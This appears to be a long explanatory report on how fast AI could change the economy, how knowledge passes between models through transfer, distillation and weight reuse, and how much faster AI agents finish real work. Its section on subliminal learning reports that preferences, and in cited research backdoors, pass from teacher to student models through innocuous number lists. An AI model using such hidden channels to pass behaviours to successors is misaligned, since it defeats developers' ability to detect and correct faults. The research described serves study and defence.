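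The long-run version of the model includes a feedback loop in which automation helps people produce new ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. Jones and Tonetti run it at two speeds. If machines keep improving at the pace of US private business since 1950, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the existing trend. If all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% in 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person. No real economy could have infinite income, so this result only means that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it. The numbers are preliminary, and slides for a talk Jones gave in May 2026 put growth in 2040 at 13% in the fast case.

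If 5% of tasks were permanent weak links that people always had to do, unlimited output of the other 95% would make the economy only about 3.6 times larger, and growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%. In the slower simulation, though, growth looks almost the same for 75 years whether or not such tasks exist, so economists could not tell from growth figures during that period whether they do.

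The historical evidence for this argument is shaky. Jones and Tonetti measured how quickly machines took over tasks by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when firms automated them. They call this measurement "heroic". They estimate that since 1950 machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT's estimates put the rate of automation at twice its true value, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

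Critics mostly dispute how soon the weak links will disappear. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), calls much of Jones's argument sensible but predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, expecting automation to come earlier than Jones assumes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to their views on weak links. This fits the finding in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how fast AI will progress.

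Two of Jones's examples show how long the last few tasks can take. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are more radiologists today, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. Self-driving cars took over 20 years to get from a US government race in the desert in 2005 to limited use on city streets. His argument is less reassuring about safety, since someone who wants to do harm with AI may need to break only one link.

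### Organizations change slowly

Even when a machine can do a task, people have to start using it. Factory owners had access to commercial electricity from the 1880s, but by 1920 electric motors provided only about half of the power in US factories. The historian Paul David, quoted in Rinehart's (2026) testimony to the US Senate, described electrification as "a long-delayed and far from automatic business". Many owners began by replacing the steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts, which gained them little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, which let owners arrange the machines in the order of the work, often in new single-storey buildings.

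Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to follow a similar path. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, "normal" includes technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They distinguish better AI methods, products that use the methods, and the spread of those products through society. Methods can improve very quickly, but they expect the spread of products to take decades because it depends on how fast people acquire skills, organizations change their routines and governments write rules.

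Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will spread slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One example is software that warned hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the developer's tests, but in hospital use it missed two thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. A faster model would not have helped, because finding the problem required results from real patients. In a September 2025 follow-up, they added that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it rather than when developers build it, which gives institutions time to influence both.

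The strongest objection is that AI needs much less installation than electricity did. A developer can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day without installing wiring or putting up buildings. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to a tool is different from reorganizing work around it.

### An S-curve through two points

New technologies often spread along an S-curve. A few people adopt first, growth speeds up as others copy them, and growth slows when few non-users remain. The usual formula is the logistic curve, in which the ratio of users to non-users grows by the same percentage each year.

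The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. According to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which compiles the results, 17.3% had done so in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. The ratio of businesses using AI to those not using it therefore rose from 0.209 to 0.326 in 322 days, or about 66% a year. At that rate, adoption would reach 50% around the end of 2028.

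The date is not a serious forecast. Figures quoted earlier in 2026, 18% for November and 22% for July, would have put 50% adoption at the end of 2029. The survey for early February gave 17.5%, and a curve through that and the November figure reaches 50% in 2051. A curve with two adjustable numbers passes exactly through any two points, so the fit is no evidence that adoption follows an S-curve. A straight line through the November and October figures reaches 50% in the autumn of 2029. The curve also assumes that every business will eventually use AI, but adoption could level off at, say, 40% and never reach 50%.

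Using all 24 surveys from that period reduces the noise, but they cover less than a year and only the lower part of any S-curve, where many different curves look alike. Businesses' plans have been a better guide over short periods. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of businesses used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, and that businesses expected the share to reach 22% within six months. In July it was just under 22%.

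The wording of the question matters too. Until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI "in producing goods or services", and about 12% of the largest firms said yes (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). By February, when the question covered any business function, around 30% did. In October 2026, after an executive order, the bureau changed "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence". The next two results for all businesses were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name does not seem to have confused many people.

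### Wide use and shallow use

Individuals have taken up AI faster than firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people in one US survey used generative AI for work in November 2025, when about 18% of firms did. OpenAI announced 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. Over roughly the same period, the share of US firms using AI, as measured by the older Census question, rose from 3–5% to 7–13%, depending on firm size.

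Part of the gap comes from what the surveys count. The Census figure gives a café with three staff the same weight as a bank with 50,000, and large firms use AI more. Weighting by employment raises the 18% in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* to 32%. The surveys may also miss employees who use a chatbot without their manager's knowledge. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69% of the firms used AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a figure of 86% among former participants in a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses.

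Use of AI can rise without firms changing how they work. Only 15% of the businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated AI into their core operations. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. So far, firms have gained access to AI quickly and reorganized slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

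The absence of an effect by early 2026 is also what the early years of a much faster change might look like. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that earlier technologies affected economic data only years or decades later, after firms had adapted, and that AI itself is still improving quickly. The absence so far is therefore weak evidence about the effect of better systems in 2030.

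### Automating the slow steps, or avoiding them

Defenders of the speed argument can reply that AI might take over the slow steps as well. A robot can run a laboratory at night, and an AI system can help a hospital find patients for a trial or draft the application to a regulator. In Amdahl's law, this raises *f*, which has a much larger effect than raising *s*. Growth eventually explodes this way in the faster of Jones and Tonetti's simulations. But cells still take time to divide, and AI can't take over many physical tasks until someone builds cheap and reliable robots.

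New firms might avoid other delays. An established insurer that wants to use AI has to retrain its staff, replace old software and persuade managers to give up part of their work. A new insurer can organize itself around AI agents from the start, just as new factories used electric motors better than converted factories did. Customers could move to the new insurer long before the old one finished reorganizing. Yotzov and colleagues found higher use of AI at younger firms, which fits this idea but is far from showing that such firms are displacing older ones.

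Even the new insurer would need a licence, enough capital to pay claims and customers willing to trust it. Some slow steps exist because people want them. A patient may prefer a drug that has been through a two-year trial, and a defendant is unlikely to want a verdict within seconds. AI could make it cheaper to prepare for the drug trial and the verdict, but regulators, courts and the public would still decide how long each takes.

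## How much knowledge actually passes from one model to the next

An exact copy of a model contains all the knowledge in the original, but a new model usually differs from the old one in size, design or training data. To measure how much knowledge passes to the new model, researchers compare it with one that started from random weights. If both end up equally good, the measure is how much less data or computing the new model needed.

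### Learning Python after English

An early measurement came from OpenAI. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) trained language models on English text and then fine-tuned them on the programming language Python. They worked out how much more Python each model would have needed if it had started from random weights. They called this amount the effective data transferred, D_T, and fitted a formula to it:

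D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python the model trains on, and N is the number of weights. For transfer from English to Python, k is 19,000, α is 0.18 and β is 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million weights that trains on 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short novel. The formula gives 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or about 142 million characters. So learning English first was worth about 475 times as much Python as the model actually read. (The measured curves in the paper suggest about 1,000 times for this case, so the formula is only accurate to within a factor of about two here.)

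With ten times as much Python, the inherited amount rises only to about 215 million characters, or 72 times the Python in the training data. The model inherits more when its pre-training data is closer to Python. When half of that data was code in other programming languages, k changed to 210,000 and α to 0.096, which nearly quadruples the inherited amount in the first example.

The formula holds only while Python is scarce. When Python was plentiful, pre-training could hurt performance. With more than 100 million characters of Python, models with a million weights did better when trained from scratch. Small pre-trained models never caught up with those trained from scratch, even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification and compare it to the bad habits of people who take up a sport late. However, they had not tuned their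 training settings for fine-tuning, and they thought large models might behave differently.

*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) extended the idea by estimating the most that pre-training could help with a given task, even with unlimited pre-training data. A developer can use this estimate to decide whether to pre-train for longer or collect more examples of the task.

### What a new model saves

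Later experiments also show that inheritance can help a great deal when new data is scarce. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) compares speech recognizers trained on 82 hours of recordings. Those that started from random weights scored 60 to 77 points worse than otherwise identical models that had first trained on other languages. One of them got stuck repeating itself on 1,145 of the 1,250 test clips. A better training recipe would have helped them, but probably not much.

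General training also makes specific tasks quicker to learn. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), the best-trained versions of some small models needed 0.15% to 1.35% as many tokens to learn a rule as models with random weights did. In *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026), several versions of one model trained on a series of reasoning exercises. A version that had already trained on 210 billion tokens completed stage 24 with about a ninth of the computing needed by a version that had trained on 2 billion.

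The saving shrinks as the amount of new data grows. *Beyond IceBERT* (2026) trained models to process Icelandic. A medium-sized model that started from existing weights did about as well on most tests as one trained from scratch on eight times as much text. The saving was fourfold for a larger model. However, a model that also kept its predecessor's vocabulary split Icelandic into 1.6 times as many tokens and needed 2.8 times as much computing to train on the same text.

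A developer can also build a larger model out of a smaller one. *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (Mallik, Janowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method that puts the old weights in the corner of a larger table, fills the rest with zeros, multiplies the old weights by 0.4 and adds a little random noise. The noise lets the new neurons learn different things, and the shrinking stops the old weights from dominating. The enlarged model starts worse than the old one but catches up within a few training steps. In tests with models of up to 1.2 billion weights, doubling the size sped up training most reliably. When models were enlarged beyond a certain factor, training from scratch was just as fast.

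How much computing you save by growing a model depends on whether you count the computing used to train the original. *μpscaling small models* (2026) grew a version of GPT-2, an early language model, until it matched a larger one trained from scratch. This took 17% of the computing used to train the larger model. Training the smaller model had taken another 28%, so the total was 45%.

In *Beyond Sunk Costs*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale, growing a model from 17 to 70 billion weights by duplicating its layers and experts. The grown model was 10.6% more accurate than one trained from scratch with the same amount of additional computing. When they also counted the computing used to train the old model, growing it worked as well as training from scratch or slightly better. By that measure, reusing the old model recovered the computing already put into it but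 gave little further benefit.

The advantage also fades as training continues. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, ran more than 450 experiments and found that the error of a reused model follows

L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E,

where D₁ is the number of tokens in the old model's training, D₂ is the number in the new training, and E is the error that no amount of training can remove. A better-trained old model gives the new one a lower starting error, but it also makes the exponent on D₂ smaller, so the new model improves more slowly. If that exponent fell from 0.10 to 0.05, for example, each doubling of the new data would remove 3.4% of the avoidable error instead of 6.7%. When Liew and Kato grew a model from half a billion to a billion weights, it was ahead of one trained from scratch at first and fell behind later.

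This may seem to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that training the old model more led to a better new one. But they gave each new model the same limited amount of further training, so a good starting point could matter more than slow improvement afterward.

A large model can also pass knowledge to a smaller one. Developers can prune the large model, removing many of its weights and retraining what remains. *Small LLMs* (2026) finds that the pruned model beats a small model trained from scratch on the same number of tokens. If the model trained from scratch gets as many tokens as the whole pruning process used, it can catch up with models pruned by removing whole blocks, but not with models pruned by removing individual weights.

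### How a student learns from a teacher

Distillation is more flexible because the new model doesn't need any of the old weights. One training step works like this:

1. Both models read the same text, such as "She poured herself a cup of".
2. The teacher computes a probability for each possible next token. Suppose that it gives tea 0.7, coffee 0.2 and cocoa 0.1.
3. The student does the same and gives tea 0.5, coffee 0.3 and cocoa 0.2.
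4. The software calculates the student's loss by multiplying the teacher's probability for each word by the negative logarithm of the student's, and adding up the results. Here the loss is 0.887. If the student matched the teacher exactly, it would be 0.802.
5. Backpropagation adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss. This pushes its score for each word up or down in proportion to the difference between the two probabilities, which is +0.2 for tea and −0.1 for each of the others.

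In ordinary training, the student would learn only from the word that came next in the text. If the writer chose cocoa, training would raise the score for cocoa by 0.8 and lower the score for tea by 0.5, although tea is usually the better guess. These changes average out over many texts, but a teacher gives the student the average straight away.

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), mostly at Apple, measured how much distillation helps by training teacher and student models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that distillation beats ordinary training only when the teacher already exists or has other uses, and the student's training budget is below a threshold that rises with the student's size. With enough data or computing, ordinary training always catches up. A developer who wants just one model and has no teacher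 is therefore better off training it directly.

Running the teacher also takes computation. Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, and running one takes two. If a student with 1 billion weights learns from a teacher with 10 billion, each token takes 6 billion operations for the student and 20 billion for the teacher. The total of 26 billion is more than four times what training the student alone would take. The developer can reduce this by storing the teacher's probabilities and using them for several students.

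A stronger teacher can make a worse student. In simplified form, the law that Busbridge and colleagues fitted is

student's error = teacher's error + what the student fails to imitate.

A better teacher has a lower error, but its predictions are harder to imitate, so the student falls further behind it. In an invented example, a teacher with an error of 2.5 leaves the student 0.2 behind, one with 2.2 leaves it 0.35 behind, and one with 2.0 leaves it 0.6 behind. The student's error is then 2.7, 2.55 or 2.6, so the middle teacher is the best choice. The teacher's size mattered only through its effect on the teacher's error. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the best teacher also depends on how much training the student gets. It limits these findings to pre-training on existing text, and they may not apply when the student writes the text itself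 and the teacher grades each token.

### Reasoning in smaller models

Distillation can pass on reasoning as well as vocabulary and facts. In January 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned several open models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its large reasoning model R1. It then tested them on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students.

| Model | Score on AIME 2024 |
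|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6% |
| Student with 7 billion weights | 55.5% |
| Student with 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% |
| 32-billion-weight model trained by trial and error, without a teacher | 47.0% |

The largest student in the table came close to a teacher about twenty times its size. It also did far better than a model that started from similar weights and had to discover on its own how to reason. The contest has only 30 questions, so this student trailed the teacher by about two questions. The students had also already learned a lot of mathematics in pre-training.

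*BRIDGE* (2025) deals with the gap between a large teacher and a very small student by first training an intermediate model. Using 10% of the available data, the intermediate model reached 86% accuracy on questions about medical concepts, and the small students improved by about 35% on average.

### Averaging models that have trained apart

R1's students used a different architecture from their teacher, which was possible because they learned from text. Averaging weights requires the networks to be much more alike. Suppose two networks have each learned to detect vertical and horizontal lines. In one, the first neuron detects vertical lines and the second detects horizontal lines, while in the other the order is reversed. Averaging their weights makes each neuron a mixture of the two detectors, so the merged network can no longer tell the lines apart.

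Starting from the same weights usually keeps two networks' neurons lined up, but only if those weights are already well trained. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) made a tiny change to one copy of an image network, trained both copies and then measured the error of networks with weights partway between theirs. After long pre-training, these networks were almost as good as the trained copies. When the copies started from random weights, the error was much higher. Developers can therefore merge models fine-tuned from the same good model, but merging separately trained models is much less likely to work.

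DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, trains one model at several sites with little communication between them. Each site trains on its own data for a fixed number of steps, perhaps 500, before the software averages the sites' weight changes. Including part of the previous direction of change in the update works better than a plain average.

Exchanging weights every 500 steps instead of every step cuts communication about 500-fold. In the earlier example, with 100,000 exchanges of 80 seconds each, transmission would take four and a half hours instead of three months. Copies that pool what they learn therefore need much less bandwidth than Hinton's comparison suggests.

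*Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that longer intervals between exchanges let the copies drift further apart and make their average less accurate. In *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025), a small language model trained on two machines had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) of 34.1 with ordinary training, 35.4 with an exchange every 128 steps and 36.4 with one every 512. With four machines, exchanging weights every 128 steps gave slightly better results than ordinary training, so differences of this size may be partly chance. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) notes that DiLoCo and its variants have worked for models of up to 10 billion weights, but that few studies have tested how well the resulting models do actual tasks.

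Two methods from 2026 loosen the synchronization requirements further. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind, lets each site continue at its own pace and merges updates once enough sites have sent them. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips with frequent breakdowns, a single group of chips spent 40% of its time on useful work, while 16 independent groups spent 86%. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces exact synchronization with approximate synchronization, so the copies never have to be quite identical. In both methods, all the copies still share one architecture.

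### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Models can also pass on things their developers never meant to teach. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues prompted a language model to love a particular animal, such as the owl, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed any lists that seemed to refer to the animal and trained a second model on the rest. The second model came to favour the same animal, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning.

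The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same model, but generally not when they started from different ones. The proposed explanation was that training a student to imitate any of its teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, so the student also picks up other behaviour if both started from the same weights. Shared starting weights therefore seemed to be necessary.

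*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* shows that they are not. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of student models on number lists and counted how many ended up favouring the animal more than every student in a control group did. The table gives that share, and how much more likely the typical student in that group became to name the animal. All but the last row are for Pythia, a family of small open models.

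| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

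Traits can pass between unrelated models, but usually far more weakly than between related ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the difference to parts of the signal that are specific to one model. Other parts are much simpler, such as how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, Pythia students still picked up 40% to 92% of the preference.

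Students that were the same model as their teacher largely lost their advantage when they learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its number lists. Tang and colleagues then found transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and pairs of the same model had no consistent advantage. A preference for bears is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites research in which the same process transferred backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's.

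Models also pass on more ordinary faults. Busbridge and colleagues warn that a student model inherits its teacher's bias even if the text it trains on is unbiased. *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026), which converts large models into smaller ones, makes the same point about biases and failure modes in reused weights. A developer who finds a fault in an old model therefore has to test every model descended from it, and filtering the training text may not be enough to keep the fault out.

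### What developers disclose

Developers describe some of what their new models inherit, but outsiders cannot work out the total. Meta, which has been fairly open, used Llama 2 to judge which web pages were good enough to train Llama 3, and in 2024 it made two small Llama 3.2 models by pruning a larger one and distilling from others. Busbridge and colleagues name Google's Gemma and Gemini among the model families that benefited from distillation during pre-training. In 2022, Anthropic described how a model can grade answers against a list of written principles and how those grades can guide further training.

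Much less is public about reusing weights in the largest models. Mallik and colleagues write that growing a trained model into a larger one is still largely absent from production pipelines, which suggests that a larger model usually starts from random weights. A new version of the same size may start from the previous version's weights, but users often can't tell. Genewein and colleagues write that AI systems creating or selecting training data for their successors is "plausibly already happening". No leading developer is known to have published what share of a frontier model's training data came from earlier models.

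Companies also reuse training code and tests, which saves time. But a company would still have these if it deleted the old model, so they are better evidence of what the organization has learned than of what one model passes to another.

### Copies, relatives and strangers

For exact copies, the inheritance claim is simply true. A copy gets everything for the cost of sending a file, including the faults.

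Models that share an architecture and a well-trained starting point can largely pool what they learn from different data, even without constant communication. A successor that continues from old weights gets a large head start, but the evidence suggests that this matters less the more new training it receives. A company that trains each model for as long as it can afford may therefore gain less from old weights than a small laboratory with little data.

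Models with different architectures can't average their weights, so Bostrom's caveat about common formats applies to them. They can still learn from each other's text, and from each other's probabilities if their vocabularies overlap enough. DeepSeek's results show that a useful skill can pass through text with modest losses, at least in mathematics, where solutions are easy to check. The model being trained learns from examples, much as a human pupil does, rather than receiving a copy of the other model's weights. But no human teacher could write 800,000 worked examples for one pupil, and DeepSeek could use the same set for every model it trained.

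## How much faster AI systems finish real work

A model that has inherited its predecessor's skills can start work at once, and it writes text far faster than anyone can type. These advantages alone don't determine how much sooner the work is finished, which people measure in three different ways.

Suppose a shop wants a new website feature that would take a programmer eight hours to code. An AI agent writes the code in 20 minutes, at 100 tokens a second. A colleague then reviews the code, and the shop releases it on the next scheduled date, so customers get the feature after nine days instead of ten. The agent produces tokens about 100 times faster than a typist and finishes the task 24 times faster than the programmer, but only the total wait matters to customers, and it falls by a factor of only 1.1.

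### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, estimates each model's time horizon, the best-known measure of progress in AI agents. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent is predicted to succeed with a given reliability. The time horizon is often mistaken for a measure of how fast the agent works.

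Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method. Experts first do the tasks, so that METR knows how long each one takes a person. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the 50% time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

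The formula for a model's time horizon does not include how long the model takes. A model with a two-hour horizon might take four minutes or four hours to finish a task that takes a person two hours. A longer horizon means that the model can do longer tasks, which may save more human work, but not that it works faster.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the horizon measure, estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a new set of tasks in January and put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, though a correction in March lowered recent values by up to 20%. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16 hours, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

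A 50% chance of success is too low for most employers. With β = 1, a model with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of two hours. Its 99% horizon would be less than five minutes, although a fitted curve is not very reliable that far from its middle.

How long a task takes also depends on who does it. In the 2025 paper, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems in a piece of software than its maintainers did. A task that takes a contractor eight hours might therefore take a maintainer about half an hour to an hour and a half. The tasks also come from software and research, and AI ability varies greatly between types of task. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) therefore extended the method to other areas, such as self-driving, but much of the data there is less robust.

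### Two hours, eight hours and thirty-two

*RE-Bench* (2024), a METR study by Wijk, Lin and colleagues, compared people and AI systems directly by giving them the same tasks and the same amount of time. The tasks were seven open-ended problems in AI research, such as making a program run faster on a chip. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each.

| Total time allowed | Result |
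|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best AI agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high |

The longer time budgets combined several attempts, and only the best one counted. Four experts working eight hours each made up one 32-hour budget, while the agents did best with many shorter attempts.

The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times faster than the experts, so they made the easy improvements early. After that, they gained little from extra time, while the experts kept improving. The agents' speed advantage therefore depended on the score required. They reached modest scores much faster than the experts but never reached the experts' best scores, so no speedup can be calculated at that level.

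These agents ran on 2024 models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Agents can now complete much longer tasks, so experts would probably need well over eight hours to overtake them.

### Ninety times faster, or 1.4

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) covers work beyond software. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and are based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years of experience. Other professionals compared the models' results with the human ones.

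An expert needed 404 minutes for the average task, and GPT-5 needed about four and a half. That makes the model 90 times faster. But its work was at least as good as the expert's only about 39% of the time, and it took a professional 109 minutes to check. If the professional checks one attempt and does the task by hand when the attempt falls short, the expected time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

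If the professional keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, it is

(4.5 + 109) / 0.39 ≈ 291 minutes.

| Way of working | Minutes per task | Times faster than an expert alone | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without any checking | 4.5 | 90 | 474 |
| One attempt, then redo by hand if needed | 360 | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| New attempts until one passes | 291 | 1.39 | 1.63 |

A faster model would hardly change the last two rows. Even if GPT-5 answered instantly, repeated attempts would take 279 minutes, 1.45 times faster than the expert alone. Higher reliability would help much more. If 80% of attempts passed, the expected time would fall to 142 minutes, 2.8 times faster than the expert. If every attempt passed but someone still checked each one, the work would be 3.6 times faster. A speedup closer to 90 times would require quicker checking or none.

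The calculation is rough. It assumes that a second attempt is as likely to pass as the first, but a model that misunderstands a task once will often misunderstand it again. However, fixing a flawed draft is often faster for a professional than starting over. GPT-5 was also released in August 2025, and better models should pass more often.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

Adding up average times in this way cannot show what happens when people use AI in their own work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial at METR that tested this. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had known for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or prohibit AI use.

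Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The models wrote code quickly, but the measured time also included the time the developers spent writing instructions, waiting, and correcting the results. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and even afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Their error is a good reason to be wary of surveys in which people estimate their own time savings.

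The first trial used the AI tools of February to June 2025. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers, making them about 1.2 times as fast, and by 4% for the new recruits. Both confidence intervals include no effect, ranging from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the recruits.

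METR calls these results unreliable and thinks the true gain is probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, even for pay, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting problems that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI.

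Some participants also struggled to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while an agent was running. A developer running four copies of an agent in parallel may finish far more in a week even if each task takes as long as before. A trial that times single tasks would not measure that gain.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Parallel copies explain most of the speed in one of the largest software projects AI has carried out. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out some common memory errors. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes how copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026 while he supervised. He guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works at Anthropic,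 which owns Bun and makes Claude.

The work used about 50 workflows, automated loops for jobs such as translating a file or fixing a failed test. In a typical loop, one instance wrote code, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, four workflows ran at once, each with 16 instances.

The 535,496 lines took 11 days, or about 48,700 lines a day. Three engineers working 225 days each on the same lines would average about 800 lines per person per day. In calendar time, finishing in 11 days rather than a year is 33 times faster.

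Three engineers who each work 1,800 hours a year put in 5,400 hours, while 64 instances running day and night for 11 days put in 16,896. By this count, each instance did about a third as much per hour as an engineer would have, so the whole speedup came from running many copies around the clock.

That probably understates the speed of each instance, since 64 was the peak number active and Sumner's log of commits (saved sets of changes) includes quiet hours. If an average of 16 were active, each did about 1.3 times as much per hour as an engineer. Each instance's speed advantage would still be small compared with the total of 33.

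The 64 instances wrote 690 million tokens in 11 days, or 726 a second. That is about 11 a second each, well below the speed at which a large model normally writes. They spent much of the time reading code or waiting for other programs, and at times a single slow search froze the disk for minutes. Most of what they wrote never became part of Bun. Assuming ten tokens a line, the million or so lines that Sumner added come to 10 million tokens, about one in every 70 written.

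About two minutes into one stage, the AI instances running in parallel began to undo one another's work because they all shared one copy of the files. Sumner had to forbid certain commands and split the instances among four copies of the files.

Writing the code was also the shorter part of the job, taking about two days according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* None of the code worked at first. At one point the instances had about 16,000 compiler errors to fix, and they then needed more than a week to make Bun pass its tests on every type of computer. The project would still have taken nine days if they had written the first version instantly.

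### From a finished port to a stable release

Users could not yet rely on the new version when Sumner merged it. Anthropic began shipping it inside Claude Code, its programming tool, on 17 June. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding an unreleased version of Bun in his installation. Sumner and his colleagues announced the stable release in *Bun 1.4* (2026) on 20 August, 98 days after the merge. In the meantime, the team carried out 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 faults that the port had introduced.

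If a port by hand had also needed 98 days between the merge and the release, it would have taken 463 days in total, compared with 109 for the AI port. That reduces the speedup from a factor of 33 to about four. Four is a rough lower estimate, because some of the 98 days went to new features unrelated to the port.

Few projects suit AI agents as well as this one. The Zig code specified exactly what the Rust code had to do, the files could be translated side by side, and Bun had a test suite with more than a million checks. Sumner says his team would never have done the port by hand because it could not stop other work for a year. In that sense, the agents made a new project feasible rather than speeding up one already planned. The computing cost about $165,000 at list prices.

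### More code than people can review

Calendar time matters even more when many people have to work together. Programmers usually submit changes as pull requests, which colleagues review before the changes become part of the main code. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year.

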